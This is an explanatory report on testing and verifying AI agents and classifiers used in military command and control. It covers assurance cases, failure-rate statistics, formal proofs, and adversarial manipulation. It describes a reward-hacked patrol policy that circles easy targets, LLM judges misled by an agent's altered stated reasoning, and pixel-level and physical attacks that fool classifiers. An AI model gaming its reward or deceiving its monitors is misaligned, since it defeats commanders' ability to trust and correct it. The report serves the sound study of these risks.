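# Verifying adaptive machine decision systems in military command and control

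## Machine decision systems in military command and control

Command and control is the exercise of authority and direction by a commander over assigned forces, together with the people, procedures and equipment that carry it out. For most of its history, staff officers did this work by hand, gathering reports, keeping a map of who was where, comparing courses of action and writing orders. Armed forces are now giving parts of that work to software that learned its behaviour from data, including large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which can also operate other programs. A commander who relies on such software would like to know beforehand how it will behave, including when an enemy tries to mislead it and after the software or the war has changed. How hard this is to predict depends considerably on which kind of system does which part of the work, and public discussion tends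 not to distinguish between the kinds.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) adopts the US military definition of command and control, which allows a useful distinction between the two terms. Command sets the intent and the starting conditions, and control changes those conditions as events unfold. An admiral who orders a task group to keep a strait open to merchant ships while staying out of a neighbour's waters is exercising command. Moving a frigate north three hours later because a convoy is late is control. The definition does not specify who or what performs each function, so one can describe software that has taken over some of the control without first settling whether doctrine permits it.

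### A shared maritime picture

Richard and colleagues work through several invented scenarios. In the simplest, a naval task group keeps a common operating picture, a shared map of the ships, aircraft and submarines around it and what each probably is. An agent maintains the map. "Agent" here means an AI model joined to tools, memory and a control loop so that it pursues a goal over many steps. This agent combines surface radar, airborne surveillance, submarine sonar and allied reports, and updates the map at regular intervals. It also chooses which platforms to query, based on its estimate of where the picture has gaps. It carries the picture across watches, so an officer who comes on duty at midnight inherits what the agent has built since morning.

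Suppose the radar shows a slow contact twenty miles off at dusk. The agent queries a patrol aircraft and gets back a blurred image. It does not query the submarine, whose sonar might have distinguished a trawler from a minelayer by its engine noise. It labels the contact a probable trawler and stores the label. The officer who takes over at midnight sees the contact as a trawler. In the scenario, the agent passes on its observations and the inferences it drew from them without marking which is which. It also chooses its own sources, so the completeness of the picture a tester would want to check depends partly on the agent itself.

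Authority has shifted in this example, even though nobody has fired anything or issued an order. Richard and colleagues borrow a scheme from the command theorists David Alberts and Richard Hayes, who describe any command arrangement by who decides what, who communicates with whom, and who knows what. The agent now holds a small decision right, the choice to query the aircraft and leave the submarine alone. The stored label changes what the midnight officer knows. Agents can change all three at once, often without anyone in the organisation deciding that they should.

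### Four kinds of system

Very different kinds of software could help maintain the same map. In fixed-rule automation, engineers write out every condition. For example, a rule might sound the alarm if a contact flies below 50 metres, closes faster than 250 metres a second and returns no friendly identification code. Rules can be poorly suited to the circumstances, and a few thousand of them can interact in ways their writers did not foresee. But a person can read a rule and work out what it will do with a given input, and the rule stays the same until somebody edits it.

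A trained classifier takes an input and returns a label, usually with a score. Engineers show it many labelled examples, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its labels mostly match theirs. Given a sonar recording, for example, it might return "trawler, 0.83" without anyone having written rules for what a trawler sounds like. Ukraine has such classifiers at the front, and UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?* reports that they take 2.2 seconds to detect a piece of Russian hardware.

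Policies learned by trial and error, the product of reinforcement learning, return actions instead of labels. A policy maps each situation to an action. During training, usually in a simulator, the procedure tries actions, scores the results with a numerical reward, and adjusts the policy to raise the expected total

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number a little below one, makes later rewards count for less. Such a policy might steer the task group's patrol aircraft, with a reward for each contact it identifies. Each action then changes what the aircraft observes next, and any flaw in the reward becomes a flaw in the flying: the policy may well learn to circle a crowded fishing ground, where identifications come cheaply. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy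 and Strategy, describe the same fault in targeting, where a badly chosen reward could teach a system to favour low-value targets because they are easy to confirm.

Language-model agents are the newest of the four. A language model is trained on an enormous body of text to produce plausible continuations, and on its own it only produces text. In an agent, a surrounding program gives the model an objective in plain language. The model writes a step, such as a query to a radar database. The program runs the query and adds the result to the text, then the model receives the longer text and writes another step, and so on. The maritime case has already introduced memory and the choice of sources. Richard and colleagues add five more properties: an agent can shift its priorities as the context changes, use tools that nobody had connected when it was approved, and combine actions in ways that no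 designer listed; its behaviour varies from run to run, with the variation accumulating over successive steps; and it can delegate subtasks to other agents in plain language. A chatbot that answers one question and retains nothing has few of these properties, and Richard and colleagues exclude it from their analysis, along with rule-based software and conventional classifiers.

Real products combine these kinds of system. The Maven Smart System, the main American platform, has classifiers that draw boxes around objects in video, an algorithm that ranks the aircraft or missiles available for a strike, and language models that answer questions about the result. Asking whether Maven works therefore means asking about each component separately, because a commander who knows how well one works still knows little about the others.

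### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Systems also differ in what the software may do with its output. A decision-support system gathers information and recommends or ranks options, while a person keeps the formal authority to decide. An autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. This distinction is independent of the four kinds. A ship's close-in gun in automatic mode can be an autonomous weapon even though it runs on fixed rules, while the maritime agent is decision support despite its flexibility.

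Rosen and Anderson-Samways give an example of how much a system can do in an advisory role. Analysts ask for targets, and the system combines intercepted calls, satellite images and civilians' social media posts into a ranked list, with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm for each. An analyst picks one and asks for strike options. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for options that use only the aircraft already overhead. The system provides one, reports that the available bomb has a larger blast radius, and revises the estimate of harm. A commander and a military lawyer then weigh the risk.

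People make every formal decision in that sequence. Rosen and Anderson-Samways object that the system still determines what they decide about, because they see a ranked list and not the sites left off it. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons covers fully and semi-autonomous weapons, but not the software that produces the list. The objection seems right, but it doesn't make the distinction useless. A person who can refuse is a real safeguard if they have the time and information to refuse well, and how often people have both is an empirical question.

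### Why armed forces want them

Military staffs collect far more data than they can review. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an estimate by the technology chief of Maxar, a satellite company, that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. At that rate, keeping up with Maxar's imagery alone would take about 31,000 analysts (85 × 365). Maxar sells imagery and so has reason to stress its volume, but military accounts also describe large amounts of data. US Central Command's version of the Maven platform drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalled that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time assembling data and 3 percent analysing it. *Borrow What Works* (Andreasen, 2026) describes an operator in Ukraine watching thirty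 live video feeds at once, picked from a larger pool.

Some threats also leave very little time to respond. Radar does not reach far past the horizon. The usual approximation for its detection range is $d \approx 4.12(\sqrt{h_1}+\sqrt{h_2})$, where $d$ is in kilometres and $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the heights of the antenna and the target in metres. For an antenna 20 metres above the sea and a missile flying 5 metres above it, the range is about 28 kilometres. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second covers that distance in about 90 seconds, and one at 800 metres a second in about 35. The crew has to detect the missile, identify it and fire within that time.

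A more general argument concerns tempo. The American strategist John Boyd held that the side that observes, orients, decides and acts faster gains an advantage, because its opponent keeps responding to a situation that has already passed. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the US campaign against Iran in 2026, made much the same case for AI tools, saying that they let leaders decide faster than the enemy can react.

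These arguments support different kinds of machine. The missile case is the hardest to rebut, but it mostly favours the fixed-rule defences that navies have had for decades. A language model that takes several seconds per step would be a poor substitute. The volume of data favours classifiers and, for reports written in prose, language models. Tempo is the argument for using agents in targeting, where militaries partly choose their own deadlines but may also have only ten minutes before a mobile missile launcher drives off.

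### Systems in use by late 2026

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to find objects in drone video. The Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds, now puts detection, planning and the ordering of strikes on one screen. In public demonstrations that CSIS describes, a user selects a detected object, compares nearby strike assets by time, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result. The number of users grew from about 20,000 in May 2025 to about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, according to CSIS and Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. The Marine Corps got wider access on 1 October, Vincent (2026) reported in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*.

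The largest test so far was Operation Epic Fury, the US air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Maven helped to identify targets, rank them and match weapons to them. Anthropic's language model Claude, which became part of the platform in late 2024, could produce target lists by category and draw up new ones from damage reports within minutes. US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 in 38 days, or about one every four minutes.

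It is harder to say how much of this the software accounts for. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, while *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) puts the tempo at more than double that of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The most quoted figure compares exercises with a war. In US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched a 2003 targeting cell of more than 2,000. All of these figures measure how many targets a staff can process, not how many were correctly identified.

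On the first day, a US missile strike hit a primary school in Minab and killed over 170 people, most of them children. By Klare's account, a preliminary Central Command assessment found that intelligence maps still showed the building as part of a military base, and that the site had entered an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told the *New York Times* that human error was the more likely cause, and Klare treats the role of AI as unclear. Outdated maps led to deaths long before AI, but a system like Maven can turn an old map entry into a target faster, leaving people less time to notice the error.

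The models inside the platform have also been changing. After Anthropic refused to drop contract limits on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon moved to exclude the company, and on 1 May 2026 the Pentagon expanded the list of AI vendors cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* reports that a court filing of 15 June also linked a government version of xAI's Grok to the campaign. The programme's management is hard to follow from outside too, and in November Pentagon spokespeople declined to confirm who directs Maven (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

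Agent Network is a step closer to the maritime scenario. The Pentagon announced it on 25 June 2026, according to MeriTalk. The Department of War's launch release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The Pacific, Southern and European commands are partners. The department promises rigorous testing and states that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets"; by that description, it is a decision-support system. However, Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the department had missed its July deadline for first demonstrations of this group of projects and had made no statement about their status. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* cites a Pentagon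 intelligence security official outside the programme, who said that keeping track of how every agent performs was already a major challenge across the department.

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command belongs mainly on the weapons side. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026 to bring the services' scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that an internal memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for initial operations. A new command of this type needs authorisation from Congress. The command's approved mission is to build and sustain unmanned forces in quantity, and it will presumably also want decision software to direct so many machines.

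Other states are also adopting such systems. Ukraine runs its war through DELTA, a battle-management system that includes the video dashboard Andreasen describes. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Germany will become the first country to receive access to Ukraine’s DELTA* (2026) announced a letter of intent in November under which Germany may use and adapt the system without access to Ukraine's combat data. According to Tech Brew, a former Israeli chief of staff said that one of the systems Israel used in Gaza could generate around 100 targets per day, compared with about 50 per year previously.

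Britain has ASGARD, a network that helps commanders to find targets, make decisions and coordinate attacks. General Roly Walker, the head of the British Army, said in June 2026 that it had cut a corps headquarters' planning cycle from 72 hours to one and that it evolves every 8 to 12 weeks, according to InternetUA's *Танк проти коня* (2026), which cites Business Insider. In an exercise in May, a headquarters in a London underground station directed units in Estonia and processed about 10 terabytes of data a day. *ARX robot first to plug into British Army’s ASGARD network* (West, 2026) reports that a ground robot has more recently fed targets into ASGARD in Kenya, and that the robot's maker claims a tenfold gain in speed. Overton (2026), writing for the charity Action on Armed Violence in *Autonomous military targeting*, objects that Britain's targeting plans put human control at risk and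 that its defence ministry fails to record civilian harm. Without such records, the ministry has little to check the system's identifications against after a strike.

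## What it means to verify a decision system

Checking an identification after a strike requires a record of what was there, but checking a system before it enters service requires a statement of what it should do. Engineers call this statement a requirement. Verification means showing that a system meets its stated requirements, and validation means showing that it suits its intended use. A system can meet its requirements and still not suit its intended use, because people sometimes write the wrong requirements.

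Suppose the navy in the maritime scenario requires its agent to label each surface contact within five minutes and to get 95 percent of the labels right in a replay of recorded sensor data. An agent can meet both requirements and still be a poor aid to an admiral who has to keep a strait open, for instance because most of the contacts it mislabels are minelayers. That agent has passed verification but failed validation. Official usage can be narrower. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which advises American government test teams, defines the two terms in its glossary only for models, simulations and data, so a Pentagon team that says it has validated something may mean the simulator.

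Richard and colleagues separate three further activities. Testing produces data about how a system behaves under stated conditions, and evaluation assesses those data against stated criteria. The third activity is deciding whether to field the system. An authority outside the test organisation typically makes this decision, weighing the evaluation against operational need, cost and schedule. Suppose a test team reports that an agent mislabelled 12 of 400 contacts, and the evaluators consider that too many for mined waters. The fleet commander may still field the agent because the enemy started laying mines last week and the alternative is two exhausted officers with a chart. That decision could be reasonable, but it doesn't make the agent more accurate, and people are wrong to cite it later as proof that the agent passed.

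### The assurance case

Engineers justify confidence in a system with an assurance case, which has three parts. The claims are statements of what must be true for the system to be acceptable. The evidence is what testers have observed that is relevant to those claims. The argument is the reasoning for why the test evidence supports a claim about the system in service. For the maritime agent, a claim might be that it misses fewer than one minelayer in 200. The evidence might be 600 recorded minelayers, all of which it labelled correctly. In the argument, engineers would have to show that those 600 resemble the minelayers the task group will meet, and that the agent on the ship is the same as the one tested.

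An assurance case can fail because its claim has no evidence, because its evidence satisfies a procedure but supports no stated claim, or because nobody has examined the inference from the evidence to the claim. Richard and colleagues are most concerned about the third failure, which can occur even when the claim is clear and the tests are careful. Test evidence comes from one version of a system, under particular conditions, at sampled points, and with particular measures. It supports a claim about the system in service only as far as each of these matches what happens in service.

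For most military equipment, the match between test and use is so well established that nobody writes out the argument that test results will hold in use. A fixed rule that sounds an alarm below 50 metres in the test will sound it below 50 metres at sea. With an agent, the tested version, conditions and sampled points can all stop matching those in use at the same time, even if the testers made no mistakes. The argument is therefore the weakest part of the verification, and more tests of the same kind add evidence without strengthening the argument.

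### What a clean test record establishes

Some simple statistics make the gap easier to see. Let $p$ be the unknown probability that the system fails in any one trial. If trials are independent, the probability that all $n$ of them succeed is $(1-p)^n$. How large could $p$ be before a clean record became surprising? Taking "surprising" to mean a chance of 5 percent,

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

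because $-\ln 0.05$ is 2.996. With no failure in $n$ trials, then, the failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95 percent confidence. The 600 minelayers give a bound of one in 200, which is where the claim above came from. The 95 percent describes the method: had the true rate been higher than $3/n$, a clean record would have turned up less than one time in twenty. It is not a 95 percent probability that the system is safe.

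Supporting a claim of under one failure in 10,000 decisions therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the bound becomes roughly $4.7/n$, and the requirement rises to about 47,000 trials. If a qualified officer takes ten minutes to score each trial, scoring 30,000 takes 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of one person's work, which is feasible for a defence ministry.

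A field exercise usually yields far less evidence. With 300 scored recommendations and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 percent. If a system had made one recommendation for each of the 13,000 targets in the Iran campaign, a 1 percent failure rate would have meant 130 bad recommendations, and a rate of one in 10,000 would have meant one or two.

The claim also has to specify whether the failure rate is per step or per task. An agent may take fifty steps to complete a task. If each step fails once in 10,000 times and any failed step spoils the result, about one task in 200 fails. A commander who mistakes a supplier's per-step rate for a per-task rate will underestimate how often tasks fail by a factor of about fifty.

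### The premises behind the number

The bound follows from the arithmetic only if the trials resemble service, the system stays the same, failures are independent, and whoever scores the trials recognises failures. The assurance case must argue for all four conditions, because a count of failure-free trials is not evidence for any of them.

A failure rate measured in trials can be relied on in service only if the trials resemble service, and an enemy will try to make the two differ. The rate is an average over a particular mixture of cases. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) defines accuracy accordingly, as the probability of an acceptable response to an input drawn from a given distribution. Suppose 1 percent of the cases in service are of a kind the tests never included, and the system fails on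 half of those. Its overall failure rate is then at least 0.5 percent, fifty times the one in 10,000 that 30,000 trials without a failure seemed to guarantee. Bad weather or an unfamiliar coast can produce such cases by accident, but an opponent looks for cases that make the system fail and then produces more of them. Experiments suggest that these cases are often easy to find.

Larwood and colleagues also distinguish accuracy from three properties that people often confuse with it. Variability is how much the response changes when the same input is repeated. Stability is how little the response changes when the input changes slightly. A display that shows green above 50 percent and red below it is unstable near 50, because a trivial fluctuation flips the colour. Robustness is whether performance degrades gracefully near and just beyond the limits of the conditions the system was designed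 for. A system can be highly accurate on a test set and still do poorly on all three, and an opponent would probably try to exploit weaknesses in stability and robustness first.

Adaptation undermines the assumption that the system stays the same. Strictly, 30,000 trials count only for the version tested. If each of ASGARD's changes, 8 to 12 weeks apart, invalidated the earlier evidence, a team would need about 360 to 540 failure-free trials every day to maintain the claim. That is a worst case, since most updates leave much of a system unchanged and some of the old evidence should carry over. For a language model, it is hard to say how much carries over, because a change meant for one task can alter behaviour on another. An agent with memory can also change without an update.

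Independence fails in two different places. In testing, it fails when a team runs the same few scenarios many times. A common approximation for the number of independent trials that a repetitive test is worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of runs per scenario and $\rho$ is the correlation between outcomes within a scenario. Take 300 scenarios with 100 runs each. With $\rho = 0.5$, the 30,000 trials are worth about 594, and the bound goes from one in 10,000 to about one in 200. Richard and colleagues cite statistical work with the same moral: correlated errors make the uncertainty look smaller than it is, even where the estimated rate is still usable.

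In service, errors are not independent, because one mistake can spread to many units. If forty units receive the same wrong label and act on it, a single mistake causes forty bad decisions. The long-run error rate may still match the test results, but a commander who planned for scattered errors has to deal with them all at once.

The remaining premise, that somebody recognises a failure when it happens, can be false even if no enemy interferes and the system is never updated. Let $d$ be the fraction of failures that the scorers catch. A clean record over $n$ trials bounds only the rate of failures they would have caught, so the bound on the rate of all failures is $3/(dn)$. If the scorers catch half of all failures, the bound doubles. For a kind of failure that nobody catches, $d$ is zero and there is no bound, however many trials the team runs.

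### Recognising a failure

A test oracle is the standard testers use to judge whether an observed behaviour is correct. A sonar classifier has a simple oracle when records show which ship made the noise. An agent that plans or allocates forces usually has none, because several plans may be good and nobody can observe how the rejected ones would have turned out. Software engineers call this the test oracle problem. Larwood and colleagues respond by grading outputs as acceptable or unacceptable instead of correct or incorrect, which is more honest but still requires somebody to decide what is acceptable.

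A scenario from Richard and colleagues shows how a competent method can miss a failure. An agent tracks the units in a theatre and recommends new tasks for them. It proposes moving a maintenance unit from one support area to another. It also proposes reassigning the unit that is screening the main effort, the attack on which the whole operation depends, one hour before that attack begins. A screening unit watches for the enemy and gives early warning, so the main force would lose that warning when it is most vulnerable.

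Testers cannot try every case, so they group cases they expect to behave alike into classes and test one from each. For an alarm that should sound below 50 metres, a contact at 30 metres can stand in for one at 20. By the same logic, the two proposals go into one class, because both move a unit from an old task to a new one. If the tester happens to pick the maintenance unit, the whole class passes without a test of the other proposal.

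An experienced tester who knew this scenario might well put screening units in a separate class. Richard and colleagues invented the scenario and made its danger easy to see. In other cases, what makes a reassignment dangerous may not appear in the data at all, for instance if two commanders agreed the timing of the attack by telephone. Listing more units and data feeds wouldn't help either, because the danger comes from how the agent combines them. Richard and colleagues conclude that evaluators first need to know which changes the agent has the authority to propose, and under what conditions.

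They also survey ways to build better oracles. Reviewers can grade each step the agent took, which is slow and expensive but exposes failures that a plausible final answer hides. Testers can also write rules about the order of events, such as "no screening unit leaves until its relief reports in place", and check every recorded run against them. These checks don't depend on how the agent words its output.

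A cheaper option is to have another language model do the grading. Some of these automated judges come close to human graders on software tasks, but in the first benchmark that compared them with experts on records of agents' work, none did well across all types of task. Their verdicts can change when the grading instructions are reworded without altering the meaning. In another experiment, changing an agent's stated reasoning but not its actions raised false positives by up to 90 percent. Richard and colleagues would use such judges for exploration and for sorting cases, but not for certification. A judge built on the same model as the agent may also share its blind spots, which would make $d$ in the bound lowest for the failures the agent is most prone to.

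### Eight assumptions in current practice

The four premises come from one formula, but real test programmes use many other methods. Richard and colleagues looked for the assumptions behind those methods. They screened 26 documents on testing, assuring or certifying AI and autonomous systems, mostly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 practices. A practice counted if the document described a distinct activity in enough detail to identify what it examined, at which stage of the system's life, and against what criterion. They then recorded what each practice assumes about the system under test, keeping only assumptions that the description stated or directly implied. This left eight assumptions in four clusters, and they argue that agents weaken all eight.

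| Cluster | What established methods assume | What an agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can divide relevant behaviour into classes | Composes actions that nobody listed |
| Specifiability | Testers know the inputs when they design the test | Picks its own sources while running |
| Specifiability | The set of connected tools and platforms is settled before deployment | Gains tools and subagents in service |
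| Stability | Repeated trials are independent draws from one stable process | Carries early variation into every later step |
| Stability | Results hold until somebody declares a change | Accumulates memory with no declared change |
| Stability | The objective stays the same from test design to execution | Reorders its priorities as events unfold |
| Composability | A component behaves in the assembly as it did in its own tests | Takes another agent's output as its input |
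| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has the time and authority to step in | Works faster and less predictably than the operator can follow |

The specifiability cluster mostly concerns whether trials resemble operational use and whether anyone can recognise a failure. Stability covers sameness and independence. Composability concerns the step from tested parts to an untested whole, which the formula leaves out. Supervisability concerns the operator and the system together. Richard and colleagues identify supervisability but do not assess methods for it, partly because doing so requires research on human subjects, which their documents don't contain.

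Richard and colleagues reviewed documents and ran no experiments. They infer the strain on each assumption from descriptions of agents and test methods, and most of the literature predates the deployment of agents. The review therefore doesn't measure how much each assumption weakens. Engineers often work with slightly false assumptions, and the review doesn't show which of the eight fail badly enough to ruin a test. Its sources are also public and mostly Western. Classified programmes may have solved some of these problems, and experienced testers at a firing range know things that no framework document records. About a dozen interviews with people the researchers knew or could reach through personal relationships add some context but don't make up for these missing sources.

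The review supports the conclusion that the published record offers no good basis for a broad claim such as "this agent is reliable". Richard and colleagues think narrower claims could be justified if the methods mature. One such claim would be that an agent is trustworthy in a stated advisory role, under stated conditions, with a measured spread between runs. The car industry similarly declares the roads, speeds and weather in which an automated vehicle may drive, and samples tests from that domain.

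War makes such a declaration much harder to write because part of the domain is whatever the opponent decides to do. Even for civilian systems, Larwood and colleagues call validating the domain an open research question. The Department of Defense guidebook states that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because they produce unpredictable outputs and are sensitive to small changes in input. It leaves the testing of generative AI to later editions.

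### What formal proof can establish

Proof offers a way around sampling. Formal methods use mathematics to determine whether an object has a stated property. For a neural network $f$, the property usually takes the form

$$\forall x \in X:\; f(x) \in Y$$

or in words, for every input in the set $X$, the output falls in the set $Y$. If the proof succeeds, it covers every point in $X$, including those an enemy would choose. Inside $X$, nobody has to worry about whether the trials resembled service, and $Y$ itself serves as the oracle.

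A small network shows how to prove a property for infinitely many inputs without running the network on any of them. It takes one number $x$ between 0 and 2 and has two neurons, each of which outputs zero if its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on. The neurons compute $\max(0, x)$ and $\max(0, x-1)$, and the network subtracts the second result from the first. Suppose we want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Bounding each neuron separately gives a first term of at most 2 and a second of at least 0, so the output is at most 2, which is too loose to prove the property. Splitting the range at $x=1$ gives a tighter bound. When $x$ is at most 1, the second neuron outputs zero, so the output is $x$, which is at most 1. When $x$ is above 1, the output is $x-(x-1)$, which is always 1. The output therefore never exceeds 1.5.

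Splitting the proof into cases scales poorly because each neuron of this type is either on or off. A network with 300 of them has up to $2^{300}$ combinations, about $2 \times 10^{90}$. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) traces the difficulty of such proofs to this exponential growth. Practical tools try to rule out large regions with bounds that are quick to compute. They split only where the bounds are inconclusive, and they also search for a counterexample.

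The standard example is ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. A prototype uses 45 small neural networks of 300 neurons each. Each network takes five numbers that describe the two aircraft and returns five scores, and the lowest score determines the advice. A property might require that the advice is never "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and closing. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a method that can prove such properties for networks ten times larger than earlier techniques could handle. Individual proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. A finished proof covers only the network, so it doesn't establish that the sensors supplied the right inputs or that the pilot followed the advice.

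An annual competition indicates the present scale of verification. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the best tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, which two researchers built in two months with an AI coding agent, settled 3,108. The problem set still includes the ACAS Xu problems, now with a time limit of about two minutes each.

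The largest network has 138 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, but some of the properties for it concern changes to a single pixel. The networks in the benchmark for transformers, the type of network behind language models, have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. The benchmark's designers shrank these networks to make proofs possible, and the networks classify only about 60 percent of ordinary images correctly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists the same sizes for these benchmarks a year earlier.

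Language models can have billions of parameters. The Department of Defense guidebook compares them with a verified network of 10,000 neurons, which it describes as orders of magnitude too small. Researchers are trying to close this gap, and Ladner and colleagues cite a September 2026 preprint aimed at large GPT models.

The proof tools also make mistakes. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer or invalid counterexample, including the winner, which gave one. The organisers generally don't know the right answers in advance, so they have an oracle problem too. They get round it by requiring any tool that claims a violation to produce an input that demonstrates it.

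Even with much faster tools, "give sound advice" would be hard to express in this framework, because someone would have to define $X$, the situations the agent may face, and $Y$, the outputs that count as sound in each. ACAS Xu has five inputs with physical meanings, whereas a planning agent might receive ten thousand words of reports. Whether its advice is sound depends on the commander's intent and on facts not in those reports, such as whether a bridge is still standing.

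One competition benchmark does deal with language. Its designers wanted to prove that a classifier recognises a question even when the user phrases it differently, for example when somebody asks a chatbot whether it is human. They generated rewordings of each sentence, used a language model to convert them to points in a 30-dimensional space, and drew the smallest box around the points. The proof covers every point in the box, but not rewordings that land outside it. It also applies only to the classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, and relies on the language model, which is not itself verified.

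Someone who can write down what counts as sound advice may still need the adviser, because checking a plan is often easier than making one. Simple arithmetic can confirm that no aircraft has two tasks at once and that the fuel is sufficient. A rule against moving a screening unit in the hour before an attack would have caught the bad reassignment. Richard and colleagues favour using formal methods for limits of this kind rather than for the mission goal itself. Software can also enforce these limits during operation. But a proof covers only the rules that somebody thought of beforehand.

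### Are human staffs held to this standard?

Military officers pass courses, take part in exercises and earn the confidence of their superiors, and they still make serious mistakes, perhaps including the strike on the school in Minab. No army puts a planning staff through 30,000 scored trials before it goes to war. If people have never met this standard, demanding it of software may keep a worse system in place.

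This is a good reason not to require a failure rate of one in 10,000 before a system can give advice, particularly where nobody knows the rate for unaided staff. It is also a reason to test whether officers do better with the system than without it, which is more useful to know and takes far fewer trials. An experiment needs about 430 scored cases in each group to distinguish an error rate of 10 percent from one of 5 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance and 80 percent power.

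The objection is weaker on how errors combine. Officers from the same staff college share some blind spots, but copies of one model share nearly all of theirs, so an error at one headquarters is more likely to be repeated at another. Human staffs also routinely check one another's work. Richard and colleagues describe a planning system in which separate agents handle supply, strikes and intelligence collection. Each produces a valid plan, but the three plans assume different positions and timings for the same forces. A supply officer and a strike planner working together would probably have noticed the conflict. Having an agent coordinate the work instead therefore removes some safeguards that were never verified or recorded in officers' qualifications, and testing the software alone won't reveal the loss.

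Commanders also have long experience of how people fail. They know that a tired officer misses things, and that one who is good at logistics in peacetime is usually passable at it in war. This is an informal argument from evidence to claim, and it is often wrong, but commanders have had centuries to correct it. Nobody yet has comparable experience with agents, whose mix of abilities is quite different from a person's. A model that summarises a hundred reports flawlessly may misjudge which of two units matters.

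A comparative experiment also depends on assumptions about the software and the opponent. If officers using the system outperform unaided officers in a trial, the result applies only to the software version and opponents in that trial. An opponent who learns that officers now rely on the system can target it, a vulnerability that the unaided officers in the control group did not have.

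## Manipulation by an adversary

An opponent who targets a decision system does not pick inputs at random, and this separates two properties that a single test score tends to blur. Reliability is performance on typical inputs, the ones a system meets when nobody is working against it. Robustness means performance on inputs that an opponent chooses, a stricter demand than the graceful degradation that Larwood and colleagues mean by the word. If $f$ is the system and $y$ the right answer for an input $x$, then

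$$\text{reliability} = \Pr[f(x)=y], \qquad \text{robustness} = \Pr[f(x')=y \text{ for every } x' \in A(x)]$$

where $A(x)$ is the set of inputs into which the opponent can turn $x$. A robustness figure means little until somebody says what $A(x)$ contains, and that depends on what the enemy can reach.

Suppose a classifier labels 990 of 1,000 test ships correctly, and the ten it gets wrong are all minelayers with fishing nets draped over the stern. If the enemy finds this out and drapes nets over all its minelayers, the classifier will miss every one. Testers could not detect this weakness from the 99 percent score alone, because the score would be the same if the ten mistakes were scattered and no enemy could reproduce them.

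An enemy can also make the classifier fail on ships it normally gets right. A simple classifier might multiply each of 10,000 pixel values by +1 or −1 and add up the results, with a positive total meaning "minelayer" and a negative one "trawler". Suppose the total for minelayers averages 233. Random variation of size 1 in each pixel gives the total a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$, so it falls below zero about 1 percent of the time. If the enemy shifts every pixel by 0.05, a twentieth of its ordinary variation, in whichever direction lowers the total, the total drops by $0.05 \times 10{,}000 = 500$. The average becomes −267, and the classifier recognises only about 0.4 percent of minelayers. Random noise of the same size would typically move the total by about 5, so a tester who added it would see almost no effect. Many real networks are more complicated than this but respond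 to small changes in their input in roughly the same way.

### Routes of attack

Adversarial manipulation is any action an opponent takes on a system's inputs, training data, memory or supply chain to change what the system does. These routes differ mainly in the access they require. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) distinguishes white-box attackers, who know everything about a model, including its internal numbers, from black-box attackers, who can only send it inputs and see its outputs.

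An enemy can alter the data a sensor has recorded, or alter the object before the sensor records it. Altering recorded data requires access to the data feed, and calculating the most damaging change directly requires white-box access to the model. Altering the object requires neither kind of access. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, describes the well-known demonstration in which a slightly modified stop sign registered as a speed limit sign. An attacker without access to the target model can also develop an attack on a similar model and try it on the target, since such attacks often transfer.

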